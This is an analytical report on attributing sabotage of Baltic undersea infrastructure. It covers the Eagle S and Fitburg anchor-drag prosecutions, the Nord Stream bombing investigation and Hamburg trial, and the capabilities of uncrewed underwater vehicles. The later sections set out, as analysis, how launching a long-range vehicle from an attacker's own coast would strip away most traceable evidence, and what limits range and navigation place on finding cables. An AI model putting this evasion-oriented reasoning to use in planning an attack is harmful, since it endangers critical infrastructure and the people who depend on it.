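The Eagle S was an oil tanker with links to Russia. On Christmas Day 2024, it dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres over several hours and damaged five cables in Finland's exclusive economic zone, according to *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The costliest damage was to Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, which was out of service for about six months.

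The best evidence came from the crew's false answer to a question about the ship's anchors. Finnish authorities contacted the tanker at 3:20 in the afternoon, after the first cable failed, and the crew replied that both anchors were up and secured. The tanker sailed on with its port anchor on the bottom for more than three hours and cut four more cables. The authorities then urged it to enter Finnish territorial waters, where armed units boarded by helicopter and met no resistance from the crew.

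An officer on the bridge of a large tanker who wrongly says that the anchors are secure may not be lying. The officer might have answered without sending anyone forward to look, especially if the alternative was an expensive delay. This excuse gets weaker as the hours pass, because the coastguard's question gives the crew every reason to check the anchors, and someone can do so by walking to the bow.

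The Helsinki Court of Appeal also distinguished the anchor's initial drop from what the crew did after the call. The district court had dismissed the case in October 2025 because it thought Finland had no jurisdiction, and the appeal court reversed that decision on 27 August 2026. Martin reports that the appeal court accepted that the drop could count as an accident, for which Finland could not have prosecuted the officers, but did not accept this of the crew's later conduct. This distinction makes the investigators' task more manageable, because they can often show what a crew did once somebody had asked about the anchor, even though they may never learn how it came down.

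The ruling sent the case back to the district court for a decision on guilt. The three accused officers had already left Finland, which may make a new trial difficult. The deadline for asking the Supreme Court to take the case was 26 October, and no appeal or retrial date appears to be public. Estlink 2's owners, the Finnish and Estonian grid operators, are claiming about €105 million from the three officers, who probably could not pay it. Roughly half of the claim is for repairs and half is for lost income.

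### The Fitburg's last morning at sea

Finland got its clearest case a year later. The Fitburg, a small cargo ship, left St Petersburg for Israel on 30 December 2025 and crossed the Gulf of Finland the next morning, dragging an anchor chain along the seabed. Finnish authorities noticed, called the ship, and seized it the same day. Kimmo Nuotio, a professor of criminal law at the University of Helsinki, thinks they had learned from the Eagle S how to stop a ship quickly and start investigating, according to Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026).

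On 5 November 2026, the Helsinki District Court convicted the captain and the bosun, the senior deckhand, of aggravated sabotage. It found that the ship had dragged its anchor chain, with the anchor's shank on the end, for about 130 kilometres, across nine telecommunications and power cables and one gas pipeline. This damaged two of the telecommunications cables, which belonged to Elisa and Arelion. The court treated the passes over the other seven cables and the pipeline as attempts.

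The ship was identified about as firmly as is possible in such cases. Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, reported from the verdict that the drag mark followed the ship's course. The mark continued eastwards as far as the edge of Russian territorial waters. The Finnish authorities caught the ship while its anchor was still down, so nobody had to reconstruct its role in the damage from old AIS data.

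How the anchor came down was less clear. The court found that the Fitburg had arrived in St Petersburg and left with its anchors raised, and that the locking mechanism worked. From this and the drag mark, it concluded that the anchor went into the water after the ship left port but before it left Russian waters. Describing that finding, Perälä writes that the anchor "fell or was lowered", so it may have first come down through carelessness.

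The court could not determine more precisely where the drag began because Finnish investigators had no drag mark to work from beyond the Russian boundary. Following the mark to its start might have shown whether the ship slowed or stopped there, as a crew would probably do before lowering an anchor on purpose. An attacker who understands this can start dragging an anchor in waters where the victim has no right to survey.

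### How the court inferred knowledge

Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the court convicted the captain and the bosun after finding that both must have known the anchor was down while the ship crossed the cables and the pipeline. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered anyone to lower the anchor, or that the bosun had helped to lower it. The court found that the captain had accepted that the ship would keep going with the anchor down. It also found that the bosun had neglected his duty to make sure the anchor was up, and had actively helped to keep the ship moving for about two more hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact.

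The two-hour delay is the most damaging evidence. The crew raised the anchor only after the authorities had observed the ship dragging it and told them so. That they could raise it suggests that the winch worked and that they could have done it sooner. How much the delay proves depends on what was said in the first call. A crew told plainly that it is dragging an anchor has no innocent reason to carry on. If the first call was a more general question, the crew may have been confused, though probably not for two hours.

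It is harder to establish what the crew knew earlier in the voyage. At eight knots, a ship covers about 30 kilometres in two hours, so roughly 100 of the 130 kilometres would have come before the first call. For that stretch, the court had to infer knowledge from the dragging itself. Distance alone doesn't prove knowledge, since the ship that dragged its anchor for 300 kilometres off Sicily in 2008 also damaged a series of cables, and such cases are usually attributed to inattention. The Fitburg case differs because it combines a long drag, a working lock and a crew that kept going after the call.

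Finnish criminal law counts a consequence as intentional if the person aimed to cause it or regarded it as certain or quite probable. Prosecutors therefore don't need to prove that there was a plan or an order. It may be enough that a captain sailed on knowing that the anchor was down and that cables lay ahead.

The court went well beyond a finding of knowledge. In deciding that the offence was aggravated, it took into account that the two men had meant to do as much harm to society as possible, and it said that only chance had kept the damage small. Someone with that aim would presumably have had a reason, but the public accounts of the verdict give none. A crew that didn't care what the anchor hit would have left the same mark on the seabed. Of the findings about the two men's state of mind, this one looks the most vulnerable on appeal.

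The defence denied any wrongdoing and disputed Finland's jurisdiction. By the closing statements in October, the possibilities before the court included an accident, a hidden technical fault and a deliberate act (Perälä, 2026, *Olivatko Suomenlahden kaapelivauriot vahinko, tahallinen teko vai seurausta piilevästä teknisestä viasta?*). The court answered the technical explanation mainly by pointing out that the lock worked. Nuotio thinks the signs of intent are somewhat clearer than in the Eagle S case, because nothing suggested that a part had failed or that the anchor had dropped by accident.

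The court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the bosun to two years and ten months. It also ordered them to pay about €1.9 million jointly for inspecting and repairing the cables, and the captain to pay about €85,000 more. On the day of the verdict, the captain's lawyer said the captain would appeal. The bosun had not decided, and no later decision from him appears to be public. The judgment is therefore not final, and a higher court could still disagree about what the two men knew or whether Finland may try them.

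### The missing flukes

The anchor on the Fitburg's chain had lost its flukes, and the remaining stump broke the two cables. Nuotio calls this a mystery and notes that the judgment barely discussed what had happened to the anchor.

Whether the anchor still had its flukes could matter quite a lot. Flukes are made to dig in, so an anchor with them is likely to catch a cable, while a bare shank may slide over one. Losing the flukes would explain how the ship could cross ten cables and pipelines and damage only two. It may also be what the court meant when it said that chance had limited the harm.

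When the flukes came off also matters. If they broke off during the drag, they should be lying somewhere along the drag mark, perhaps in Russian waters, and finding them would show how far the ship had dragged a complete anchor. The crew might also have noticed the jolt. If the ship left port with a broken anchor, that is consistent with poor maintenance and slightly weakens the theory of maximum harm, because a saboteur with a choice of anchors would want one with flukes. The fracture surfaces could help to show when the flukes broke off, since an old break would be more rusted than a fresh one. The court evidently thought it could convict without settling this question, and it probably didn't need the answer to decide whether the two men knew that something was dragging.

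### Two men and no state

The verdict attributes the damage to a captain and a bosun. It could hardly have gone further, because a criminal court tries only the people prosecutors charge, for the acts in the charge, and this charge did not allege an order from anyone aboard the ship or from a government.

The captain is Russian, the ship had come from St Petersburg, and the anchor went down in Russian waters, but none of this is evidence that the Russian state was involved. Every ship that leaves St Petersburg passes through Russian waters, and many merchant captains are Russian. To connect the dragging with a government, investigators would need evidence such as a payment, a message, or a crew member's account of an instruction.

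Finland had an unusually good chance of finding evidence of an order from ashore. It had seized the ship with the crew aboard, ten months passed before the verdict, and the two defendants stayed in the country under travel bans. There may have been no order. If there was one, either it left no trace that prosecutors could use or they chose not to reveal it. The Fitburg case therefore provides a firm answer about the ship's role, a good but contested one about the crew's, and no answer about whether anyone else was involved.

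### The case for accident and bad seamanship

Martin reports that officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas said their governments were increasingly confident that the Baltic damage was accidental and that the Kremlin did not direct it. The officials are unnamed and the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't test these assessments. The governments are hardly sympathetic to Russia, so they are less likely to have been looking for an excuse to clear it, but they might still prefer an accident to an attack that they would have to respond to.

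The ships involved make accidents more likely. Many of the Baltic incidents involved what officials call Russia's shadow fleet, up to 1,000 ageing vessels with obscure owners that carry oil and other goods under sanctions, often under the flags of states that exercise little control over them. An owner who hides behind shell companies has less reason to spend money on winches or good crews. When many such ships cross a shallow gulf full of cables, some will drag their anchors. The ICPC's figure of about 60 anchor faults a year worldwide suggests that anchors often damage cables by accident.

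Bad seamanship can also explain behaviour that looks guilty. Crew members who have dropped an anchor by mistake may hide the error and tell the coastguard that everything is in order, to avoid a delay, a fine or losing their jobs. The storm in the Newnew Polar Bear case is reasonably consistent with this explanation, and the appeal court in the Eagle S case thought it possible that the tanker's anchor began dragging by accident.

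A single crew could plausibly fail to notice a dragging anchor for hours, but it is harder to explain this way why the Eagle S and the Fitburg both carried on after the authorities had contacted them. On the other hand, a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would have been foolish to continue while the coastguard was watching. The behaviour fits a stubborn or indifferent crew at least as well as one following instructions.

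The officials Martin quotes spoke before the Fitburg verdict, which may have changed some minds but need not have. The officials were mainly ruling out direction by the Kremlin, while the court was deciding what the ship's captain and bosun knew. If the two men realised that the anchor was down and did not care what it broke, the court was right to convict them, and the officials were also right that Moscow had not directed them.

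## Tracing a covert attack to the people behind it: Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022, bombs tore open Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. Whoever planted them had probably left days earlier, so investigators had no ship to examine, unlike in the Baltic anchor cases, where they had a ship and its crew but could not show that anyone had sent them. German investigators now believe the attackers worked from a hired sailing yacht, and a former Ukrainian army officer is on trial in Hamburg.

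Nord Stream 1 and Nord Stream 2 each consist of two parallel pipes, called strings. Nord Stream 1 carried about half of the gas Germany used each year until Russia stopped deliveries in August 2022. Nord Stream 2 never entered service, but it was full of gas. The explosions wrecked three of the four strings.

### Four blasts in 17 hours

Seismic stations in northern Europe recorded two events that day near the Danish island of Bornholm. In *Seismic analysis of the Nord Stream underwater explosions*, Lund, Eggertsson and colleagues timed the first at 00:03:25 UTC, southeast of the island. The second came at 17:03:50, to the northeast, and consisted of three blasts about seven seconds apart. The seismologists separated the blasts partly by comparing the recording with a delayed copy of itself. If the two match at a delay of seven seconds, one blast probably followed another similar one by seven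 seconds.

Automatic systems placed the events 6 to 9 kilometres from the spots where gas was reaching the surface. Closer analysis reduced the gap to a few kilometres. The distances between the three later blasts are known more precisely, because the delay between the arrival of two blasts' signals varies slightly from station to station, depending on which blast was nearer. Two of these blasts were about 220 metres apart, and the third was probably about 6 kilometres to the southwest.

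This pattern almost rules out an accident. No anchor could break pipes 6 kilometres apart within 15 seconds. The later group of blasts came 17 hours and 25 seconds after the first blast, which suggests that the attackers used timers.

Lund and colleagues could not match any of the blasts to one of the leaks, on Nord Stream 2 in Sweden's exclusive economic zone. Prosecutors allege at least four bombs, so there may have been another blast that the stations did not pick out.

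### How large were the bombs?

The size of the bombs affected who was suspected, since a few divers on a small boat could handle 20 kilograms of explosive much more easily than several hundred. Seismologists usually estimate the size of a blast by comparing its magnitude with those of explosions of known size. For Nord Stream, this gave the equivalent of 100 to 200 kilograms of TNT for the first blast and 200 to 400 for the other three combined. Ukrinform's *Nord Stream hit with blast with TNT equivalent of 700 kg* reports that Ukraine's space agency put the total at about 700 kilograms.

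These estimates were probably far too high, because most of the shaking came from high-pressure gas bursting out of the broken pipes. Heyburn and colleagues (2024), in *Seismic and infrasonic signals used to characterize Nord Stream pipeline events*, compared the recordings with recordings of small local earthquakes and of wartime mines that NATO blew up in 2019. Explosions usually produce stronger compression waves, relative to sideways shearing waves, than earthquakes do, and by this test the Nord Stream events looked very different from earthquakes. But they also lasted too long to be simple explosions. Low-frequency sound from one of them lasted about 2,000 seconds in southern Germany, where the sound of a single explosion should have lasted no more than about 600.

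A second clue was the absence of expected pulses from the recordings. An underwater explosion creates a bubble of gas that swells and collapses repeatedly, and larger charges make it pulse more slowly. By a standard formula, 200 kilograms of TNT at a depth of 75 metres would produce a pulse about every 0.3 seconds. Lund and colleagues did not find the pulses their first estimates predicted. When they modelled the escaping gas together with an explosion, they estimated the charges at less than 50 kilograms of TNT. Steinberg, Gestermann and colleagues (2024), in *Source analysis of the 2022 Nord Stream and 2023 Balticconnector underwater explosions*, reached about the same upper limit and noted that smaller charges would also fit.

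The correction made it more plausible that the attackers used a small boat, but it weakened the recordings as proof of a bomb. If escaping gas can account for nearly all of the signal, a pipe that breaks for some other reason may produce a similar one. Steinberg and colleagues found that escaping gas could also explain the signal from Balticconnector, which an anchor probably broke. A single rupture at Nord Stream would therefore have been much harder to classify from the shore. Investigators had to examine the pipes to prove that somebody had used explosives.

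### What investigators found on the seabed

The most detailed public account of the evidence is *StB 60/25* (2025), in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) refused to release the main suspect. Investigators used research ships and underwater robots to inspect the breaks. The damage showed that explosives had gone off on the outside of the pipes. Metal fragments from the sites carried traces of RDX and HMX, powerful explosives used almost exclusively by armed forces.

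The BGH put each bomb at 14 kilograms or more, and prosecutors now allege between 14 and 27. These figures are consistent with the seismology. RDX and HMX are roughly 1.6 times as powerful as TNT, so 27 kilograms would equal about 43 kilograms of TNT, just under the limit from the models.

Together, the blast times, the damage and the explosive residue leave almost no doubt that this was sabotage. They barely help identify the culprit, because many armed forces have RDX and HMX and several states had a reason to want the pipelines gone.

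### Why Sweden and Denmark stopped

Sweden, Denmark and Germany each opened an investigation. The Swedish prosecutor closed his case in February 2024 after finding no sign that Sweden or its citizens were involved and concluding that Swedish courts had no jurisdiction. Copenhagen police closed the Danish case later that month because, although they had found deliberate sabotage, there were not enough grounds for a criminal case in Denmark. Neither country publicly named a culprit.

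The official reasons for these decisions mostly concern whether either country had a case of its own to bring, though some people take the decisions as a sign that the evidence was weak or that somebody wanted to hide the truth. The bombs went off in the two countries' exclusive economic zones, outside their territorial seas. Germany had a stronger claim because the pipelines come ashore there, and the BGH accepted that the attack had put German parts of them out of use.

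Sweden passed material to the German investigators, but it is less clear whether Denmark did. *Nord Stream on Trial* (Teige, 2026) reports that a Danish member of parliament asked whether the authorities had given Germany their evidence and that the question remains unanswered.

### The yacht

A middleman chartered the Andromeda, a sailing yacht, from a German company for several weeks. He said openly that it was for other people, presented forged identity papers, and insisted on a yacht without AIS. He also asked for a dinghy, which could be used for diving. According to the BGH, up to seven men were aboard from early September 2022, and they kept no logbook.

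Witnesses saw the yacht southeast of Karlskrona in Sweden and in the harbour of Christiansø, a small Danish island near Bornholm. When it called at Kołobrzeg in Poland, border guards checked the crew, who showed forged Bulgarian identity cards. After it returned to Wiek, on the German island of Rügen, witnesses watched people carry diving suits and air cylinders ashore. The charter company's employee came to collect the yacht at the agreed time and found nobody aboard, and no one ever asked for the deposit back.

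In January 2023, investigators found traces of RDX and HMX below deck, especially on a table in the cabin. The company had not chartered the yacht to anyone else in the meantime, so the traces probably date from that voyage. They do not prove that the explosive on the table came from the same batch as the explosive on the pipes. Somebody could also have planted them during those four months, though that person would have needed to know about an obscure charter.

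The BGH relied on a combination of evidence that was unusual for a sailing crew: forged papers, military explosives, deep-diving equipment, and a location near the pipelines just before they blew up. No single item would have been enough, and no witness appears to have seen anyone place a bomb.

### From the yacht to a passport photograph

The crew's trip home gave investigators a way to identify one of them. The owner of a transport business told investigators that an employee had collected several people and their diving equipment from the Andromeda on 23 September and driven them by minibus through Poland to Ukraine. Polish border records show the minibus crossing that evening. One passenger presented a Ukrainian passport that the authorities later judged forged because its number belonged to a woman's passport, but its photograph showed the man who had carried it.

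The same man had entered Poland from Ukraine on 4 September, in time to join the yacht. Investigators compared the photograph with one in an apparently genuine passport that Serhii Kuznietsov had used at the North Macedonian border in 2024 and when he entered Poland in August 2025. An expert concluded, with a probability bordering on certainty, that both photographs showed the same person.

The weakest evidence in this chain is about who rode in the minibus. In the BGH's account, it came from the driver's employer, and the court did not mention a statement by the driver. If the man with the forged passport got in somewhere else, the photograph would prove only that he had travelled under a false identity.

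The BGH inferred Kuznietsov's role partly by elimination. Unlike other suspected members of the crew, he had no known training in diving, sailing or explosives, and a yacht had little room for someone without a task. His lawyer had told the court that he was an officer in a Ukrainian special unit. The judges therefore thought he had very probably coordinated the others: a skipper, an explosives expert and four divers.

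### Arrests and extradition

German prosecutors have issued seven arrest warrants in the case. Italian police arrested Kuznietsov on 21 August 2025, and Italy handed him over to Germany that November after months of legal argument.

The other suspect in custody is Volodymyr Zhuravlev. Polish police detained him in 2025, but a Warsaw court refused to extradite him, citing a lack of evidence linking him to the attack, according to Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia's invasion* (2026). The judge also reasoned that a country fighting a defensive war may lawfully destroy an enemy's pipeline. Zhuravlev went to Ukraine and then, in 2026, to Croatia, reportedly for the filming of a movie about the Nord Stream bombings. Police arrested him again in August, and he has applied for asylum in Croatia.

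The Warsaw judge and the BGH disagreed about the law more than about the facts. The BGH held that the pipelines were civilian objects even if Russia spent the gas revenue on its war, and that people disguised as civilians cannot claim a soldier's right to attack. It also refused Kuznietsov immunity for acts on behalf of a state. So even after investigators identify a suspect, that person may never stand trial if a court thinks the attack was lawful.

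### What prosecutors allege and what courts have found

The BGH found a strong suspicion against Kuznietsov, which in German law means a high probability of guilt on the evidence gathered so far. This is enough to hold someone before trial, but the court did not decide whether he was guilty. It also considered it highly probable that a foreign state had directed the attack, citing the military explosive, the quality of the false documents, the crew's expertise and the political aim. The judges discussed Ukraine's responsibility only as an assumption, to address the argument about lawful warfare.

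German prosecutors allege that Kuznietsov and six accomplices, all military personnel, acted on orders from Ukrainian state authorities, according to *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors* (Ford, 2026). They say the aim was to stop the gas permanently and deprive Russia of money for the war. Meduza reports that investigators regard Roman Chervinskyi, an officer in Ukraine's security services, as the organiser. No court has confirmed any of these claims.

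The trial opened on 14 October 2026. The charges include causing an explosion, disrupting public services and being an accomplice to a war crime, according to the Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026). Kuznietsov denies taking part. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, denies that his country was involved, and the German government has declined to comment while the case is before the court. German prosecutors have therefore made a legal attribution, accusing a close ally of ordering the attack, but the German government has not made a political one.

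h.ua's *Суд Гамбурга відхилив клопотання адвокатів Сергія Кузнєцова про закриття справи* (2026) reports the defence's argument that no direct evidence connects Kuznietsov with the yacht or the explosions and that investigators found none of his DNA aboard. The lack of DNA is a fair point, though investigators did not examine the yacht until months later. His lawyers also say that he was in Ukraine when the pipelines blew up. Prosecutors agree that he had left by then, but because the bombs were on timers, a useful alibi would have to cover the two weeks or so when the yacht was at sea.

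Some of the defence's other arguments make Ukraine's denial harder to believe. Kuznietsov's lawyers told the BGH that the bombers had obviously worked for a state, because this would support a claim to immunity. In Hamburg, the court heard letters in which Chervinskyi and another colonel stated that Kuznietsov had served directly under Chervinskyi in the special operations forces in the summer and autumn of 2022. The letters place the defendant under the alleged organiser's command at the time of the attack, and they come from people with no obvious reason to help German prosecutors. They contain no claim, however, that Kuznietsov or Chervinskyi attacked a pipeline.

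The court is still hearing evidence. In November it called a German navy mine diver to explain whether divers could have placed explosives at a depth of 80 metres, according to Radio Hamburg's *Im Nord-Stream-Prozess sagt Minentaucher der Bundeswehr aus*. According to Life.ru's *Яхта, телефон и часы Garmin* (2026), a Russian tabloid report, the court had also summoned, for early December, forensic examiners who had studied Kuznietsov's phone and watch. Location data from either device could be much stronger evidence than a photograph that he was aboard. The German broadcaster DW has also reported that he allegedly incriminated himself in phone calls that the authorities intercepted while he was in Italian custody.

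By early December, the court had held about a third of the planned hearings. In *Следствие подвели*, a report in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Бойков and Костина (2026) put the last planned hearing in June 2027 and found no date for a verdict.

### Accounts that blame other states

Several Western countries initially suspected Russia, which had the equipment and had been using gas supplies to put pressure on Europe. Four days before the blasts, a Danish patrol boat had photographed the SS-750, a Russian submarine rescue ship that carries a small submersible, east of Bornholm. The ship's presence there was a good reason to investigate and is still the most suggestive evidence against Russia. But nobody has publicly shown that the ship or its submersible touched the pipelines, and Russia would have been destroying its own property.

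Russia blames American and British intelligence. In February 2023, the American journalist Seymour Hersh made a similar accusation, writing that US Navy divers had planted the charges during a NATO exercise in June 2022 and that a sonar buoy dropped by a Norwegian plane had later set them off. Hersh relied on one unnamed source, the American and Norwegian governments denied the story, and no physical evidence for it has emerged.

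In April 2025, the German parliament's research service wrote that nobody had proved any of the theories (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2025). The evidence in the BGH's decision of December 2025 makes the American and Russian versions much less likely. Both would require the Andromeda to have been a decoy, with explosive on the cabin table and a crew who went home to Ukraine. A more plausible explanation is that the crew carried out the attack. However, the evidence from the yacht does not rule out help from another government, and a conviction would not establish how far up the Ukrainian state the orders came from.

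Ship tracking produced a lead that has gone nowhere and may have been false. Soldi, Gaglione and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures*, searched AIS data and satellite radar images for ships that had behaved oddly near the pipelines. They found a large vessel that had spent days approaching the pipelines and drifting away again, and whose owners were hard to identify. Navy officers told them that it could have supported an attack with an ROV, but they acknowledged that it might have been waiting for orders. The ship would have been a plausible suspect if investigators had never found the yacht.

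The Andromeda, by contrast, had no AIS signal to analyse. Soldi and colleagues suggested that analysts could narrow a search by excluding vessels too small to threaten a pipeline, but many analysts would then have excluded a sailing yacht like the Andromeda.

### If an uncrewed vehicle had placed the bombs

The physical evidence proved sabotage, but investigators traced the attack to Kuznietsov through the yacht, the papers and the journey home. How many of these leads a UUV would have eliminated depends mainly on where the attackers launched it. The table compares a UUV launched from a hired yacht with a long-range AUV launched from the attackers' own coast.

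| Evidence in the Nord Stream case | UUV launched from a hired yacht | AUV launched from the attackers' own coast |
|---|---|---|
| Blast times, damage and explosive residue on the pipes | Still there | Still there |
| Charter, middleman and forged papers | Still there | Gone |
| Sightings at sea and checks in harbour | Mostly still there | Gone |
| Diving equipment | Replaced by a vehicle and its launching gear | Gone |
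| Explosive residue in the cabin | Still there if the crew handled the bombs aboard | Only in the attackers' own workshop |
| Minibus, border records and passport photograph | Still there, but for fewer people | Gone |
| Phones, messages and colleagues' statements | Still there | Still there, but mostly out of investigators' reach |

An underwater vehicle on a hired yacht would mainly have replaced the four divers. A crew of three might have been enough, with fewer passports and fewer people who could talk. They could also have stayed farther from the pipelines. But they would still have needed a boat, a harbour and a way home, so the German investigation could have proceeded in much the same way.

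Launching from the attackers' own coast would have hurt the investigation far more. Nobody would have handed over a yacht in Germany, shown a false card in Poland or left residue on a table that German police could examine. Investigators would have had four blast sites, a common military explosive and a list of states that disliked the pipelines. They could still have argued that a state was responsible, because few other groups could send a vehicle that far with several bombs, but they would have had much less evidence of which state it was.

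The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of a UUV, because the Andromeda's crew were careless. They could have cleaned the table, returned the yacht properly and collected the deposit. A careful crew of divers might have left fewer traces than a careless team with a UUV, especially if the vehicle broke down and stayed on the seabed.

Some of the best evidence about an attack also comes from people who know the plan. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that a European intelligence service had warned the CIA three months before the explosions that Ukrainian special forces planned to attack the pipelines with divers. A UUV operation also needs planners, technicians and somebody to approve it, so its plan could leak in the same way. Those people might eventually be arrested abroad, as Kuznietsov and Zhuravlev were, but only if investigators had first learned their names.

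## What uncrewed vehicles can do and which evidence they remove

If the Nord Stream attackers had sent an AUV from a distant coast, they could have avoided leaving most of the evidence that led investigators to them. But only large AUVs can travel that far. A vehicle with a shorter range needs a support vessel nearby, and investigators can look for that vessel much as they look for a ship that has lost an anchor.

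### Range, depth and cost

Big vehicles travel farther than small ones mainly because battery space grows faster with size than drag does. An AUV that is twice as long, wide and high has eight times the volume for batteries but only four times the surface area exposed to drag, so it can go about twice as far at the same speed. Drag also rises roughly with the square of speed, so a vehicle that doubles its speed uses about four times as much energy per kilometre. Many AUVs therefore cruise at around three knots, a walking pace.

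The Sea Dart, a small, low-cost AUV made by the American company Leidos, is 15 or 23 centimetres across. It can run for 19 hours and dive to 600 metres, according to Marine Technology News' *Deep Strike* (2025). At three knots it could travel about 105 kilometres, or half that distance out if it had to return. An EEZ can extend 370 kilometres from the coast, so for many targets somebody would have to carry a Sea Dart most of the way. It also could not dive deep enough to reach the unburied cables of the open ocean.

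A support vessel saves the vehicle's battery. The crew also lifts the vehicle in and out of the water, charges it, loads its instructions and reads its data. The ship can use sonar to give the vehicle its position. An attacker willing to lose the vehicle can skip the return trip, which doubles the vehicle's reach but may leave valuable evidence on the seabed.

Larger AUVs can operate without a support vessel. The Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg says its Hugin Endurance can work for 15 days and travel about 2,200 kilometres, enough to leave harbour, survey a distant stretch of seabed and return. Similar deep-water survey vehicles cost millions of dollars.

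The US Navy's Orca, built by Boeing, is bigger still. With its payload section fitted, it is 26 metres long and can carry about seven tonnes of cargo. Its intended range is around 12,000 kilometres, but it has to come up to run the diesel generator that recharges its batteries. In 2022, the US Government Accountability Office found the project at least three years late and $242 million, or 64%, over its original estimate. At that level of spending, each vehicle costs more than $100 million, including development.

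Underwater gliders are an exception to the rule about size, because even a small one can stay at sea for months. They move by making themselves slightly heavier or lighter than water and gliding on their wings as they sink or rise, which takes very little energy. The Pentagon valued one that the Chinese navy seized in 2016 at about $150,000. But gliders are slower than walking pace and have little power to spare for physical work. In a 2024 numerical study described by Marine Technology News, researchers at China's Northwestern Polytechnical University considered using groups of large gliders to strike seabed targets, but they did not test this at sea.

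Depth is no longer much of an obstacle for a rich state. In 2020, Russia's Vityaz-D AUV reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, about 10 kilometres down. It is harder to build a cheap vehicle that can dive deep, travel far and do something useful when it arrives.

### Finding a cable without satellites

Satellite navigation signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so an AUV must estimate its position by adding up its movements. Gyroscopes and accelerometers record how it turns and speeds up. Another instrument measures the vehicle's speed by bouncing sound off the seabed and detecting the change in the echo's pitch. Every measurement has a small error, and these errors build up in the position estimate.

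A good navigation system drifts by about 0.1% of the distance travelled, so after 100 kilometres the vehicle might be 100 metres from its estimated position. With cheaper instruments that drift by 1%, the error would be a kilometre. Drift is worse in mid-water over a deep ocean, where the seabed may be too far away to return a useful echo. A vehicle can correct its position by surfacing for a satellite fix.

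The cable's charted position may also be wrong. John Aitken, a former submarine commander, explains in *Undersea Cables Are Vulnerable to Sabotage* (2025) that cables drift sideways as ships lay them, more so in deep water, and that some older ones predate civilian use of GPS. Picking out a cable requires sonar that can resolve details of one or two metres, and mapping the area reliably requires a slow survey in overlapping rows. A vehicle that arrives 100 metres off course must search for a cable about two centimetres across, which may be under sediment. A gas pipeline a metre wide is a much easier target.

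Unexpected obstacles are also a problem. A submerged AUV can communicate over long distances only by sound, which carries too little data for live video, so a distant operator cannot see a fishing net in its path and tell it what to do. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Autonomous Ghosts are Reshaping Irregular Warfare and Maritime Security*, Laurel Baker lists terrain, marine life and collisions among the things a vehicle has to handle by itself. She also cites the RAND researcher Scott Savitz, who thinks better autonomy will require large test sites, more sensor data and better ways to communicate.

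### Russia's deep-sea directorate and the 235th Centre

According to *The Growing Risk of Militarized Unmanned Submersibles* (Mathewson, 2021), at least 55 states owned or had once owned UUVs by 2021, and at least 30 could build them. Most of these vehicles were unarmed and did surveillance work. Very few states have vehicles in the Orca's class, so the vehicles that could remove the most evidence from a scene have the fewest possible owners.

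Russia attracts most of the suspicion in Europe, largely because of GUGI, but GUGI's best-known craft are crewed. *Stalking the Seabed*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a group of small nuclear-powered submarines with titanium hulls. One of them, the Losharik, has a hull of seven joined spheres that lets it work at depths of up to 2,500 metres. On long voyages these submarines depend on a much larger mothership. The surface ship Yantar can carry a three-person submersible and probably also carries ROVs and AUVs.

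RUSI's *Seabed War* calls two other GUGI craft, the Rus and the Konsul, "autonomous deep-sea vehicles", which can mislead readers because both carry a crew. "Autonomous" here has an older meaning, that no cable connects the craft to a ship.

The same article, by Oleksandr Danylyuk, describes a newer organisation that specialises in uncrewed vehicles. In 2023, GUGI began working closely with the branch of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, that handles covert sabotage and coups. Together they created the 235th Specialist Training Centre in occupied Crimea. In 2024 and 2025, the centre recruited experienced naval saboteurs and submariners to teach them to use uncrewed vehicles at great depth and to work without showing a Russian flag.

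The centre's two most senior officers have backgrounds in espionage and previously worked in Russian diplomatic missions. Danylyuk infers from this and from the training that the centre will very probably use people under unofficial cover, including foreigners. He also expects it to recruit separatists, extremists or radical environmentalists who have their own reasons to attack an oil or gas installation. If he is right, investigators might catch everyone on the boat and find that none of them is Russian.

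Danylyuk relied partly on classified Russian documents that several European intelligence agencies gave him, and says they are undoubtedly authentic. Outsiders cannot check this, and the agencies chose which documents he saw. The details of units, postings and recruitment are specific enough to take seriously. He forecasts the use of proxies, but does not describe any attack the centre has carried out.

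GUGI may also be working on other methods of disabling cables. In September 2026, The Maritime Executive's *Russia Develops Untraceable Method to Disable Subsea Cables* reported that a NATO operation had uncovered evidence of a new method.

### China, the AUKUS countries, Hamas and the Houthis

In 2025, engineers at the China Ship Scientific Research Centre published the design of a cable-cutting device that crewed and uncrewed submersibles can carry, for use at depths of up to 4,000 metres. The publication alarmed people because few governments discuss such tools openly, but the designers presented the device as equipment for civilian seabed work. Owning a cutter is weak evidence of a plan to attack, because cable repair ships also use ROVs with cutters, and their crews often have to cut a damaged cable before lifting it.

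In December 2023, the defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States announced a project under their AUKUS partnership to launch and recover underwater vehicles through the torpedo tubes of existing submarines, for strikes as well as surveillance. A submarine is well suited to supporting a covert operation because it broadcasts no AIS signal and few people can see it. Recovering the vehicle is difficult, though. The US Navy reported in 2025 that one of its AUVs had repeatedly failed to get back into a submarine's torpedo tube in a Norwegian fjord, and a surface ship had to collect it. Later attempts from the submarine succeeded.

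Armed groups have simpler vehicles. In May 2021, Hamas tried to attack Israel's offshore oil and gas installations with an explosive UUV, but Israeli forces destroyed it before it reached its target. Mathewson thinks this was possibly the first time a non-state group used an armed UUV.

The Houthis captured an American REMUS, a small survey AUV, off Yemen in 2018. It is not known whether they ever got it working again. On 17 February 2024, the US military struck a Houthi UUV. The military said this was the first UUV it had seen the group use since the attacks on shipping began. A week later, the Rubymar's anchor apparently cut three Red Sea cables. The timing helps explain why people suspected underwater drones, but the military described the vehicle as a threat to ships and did not mention cables.

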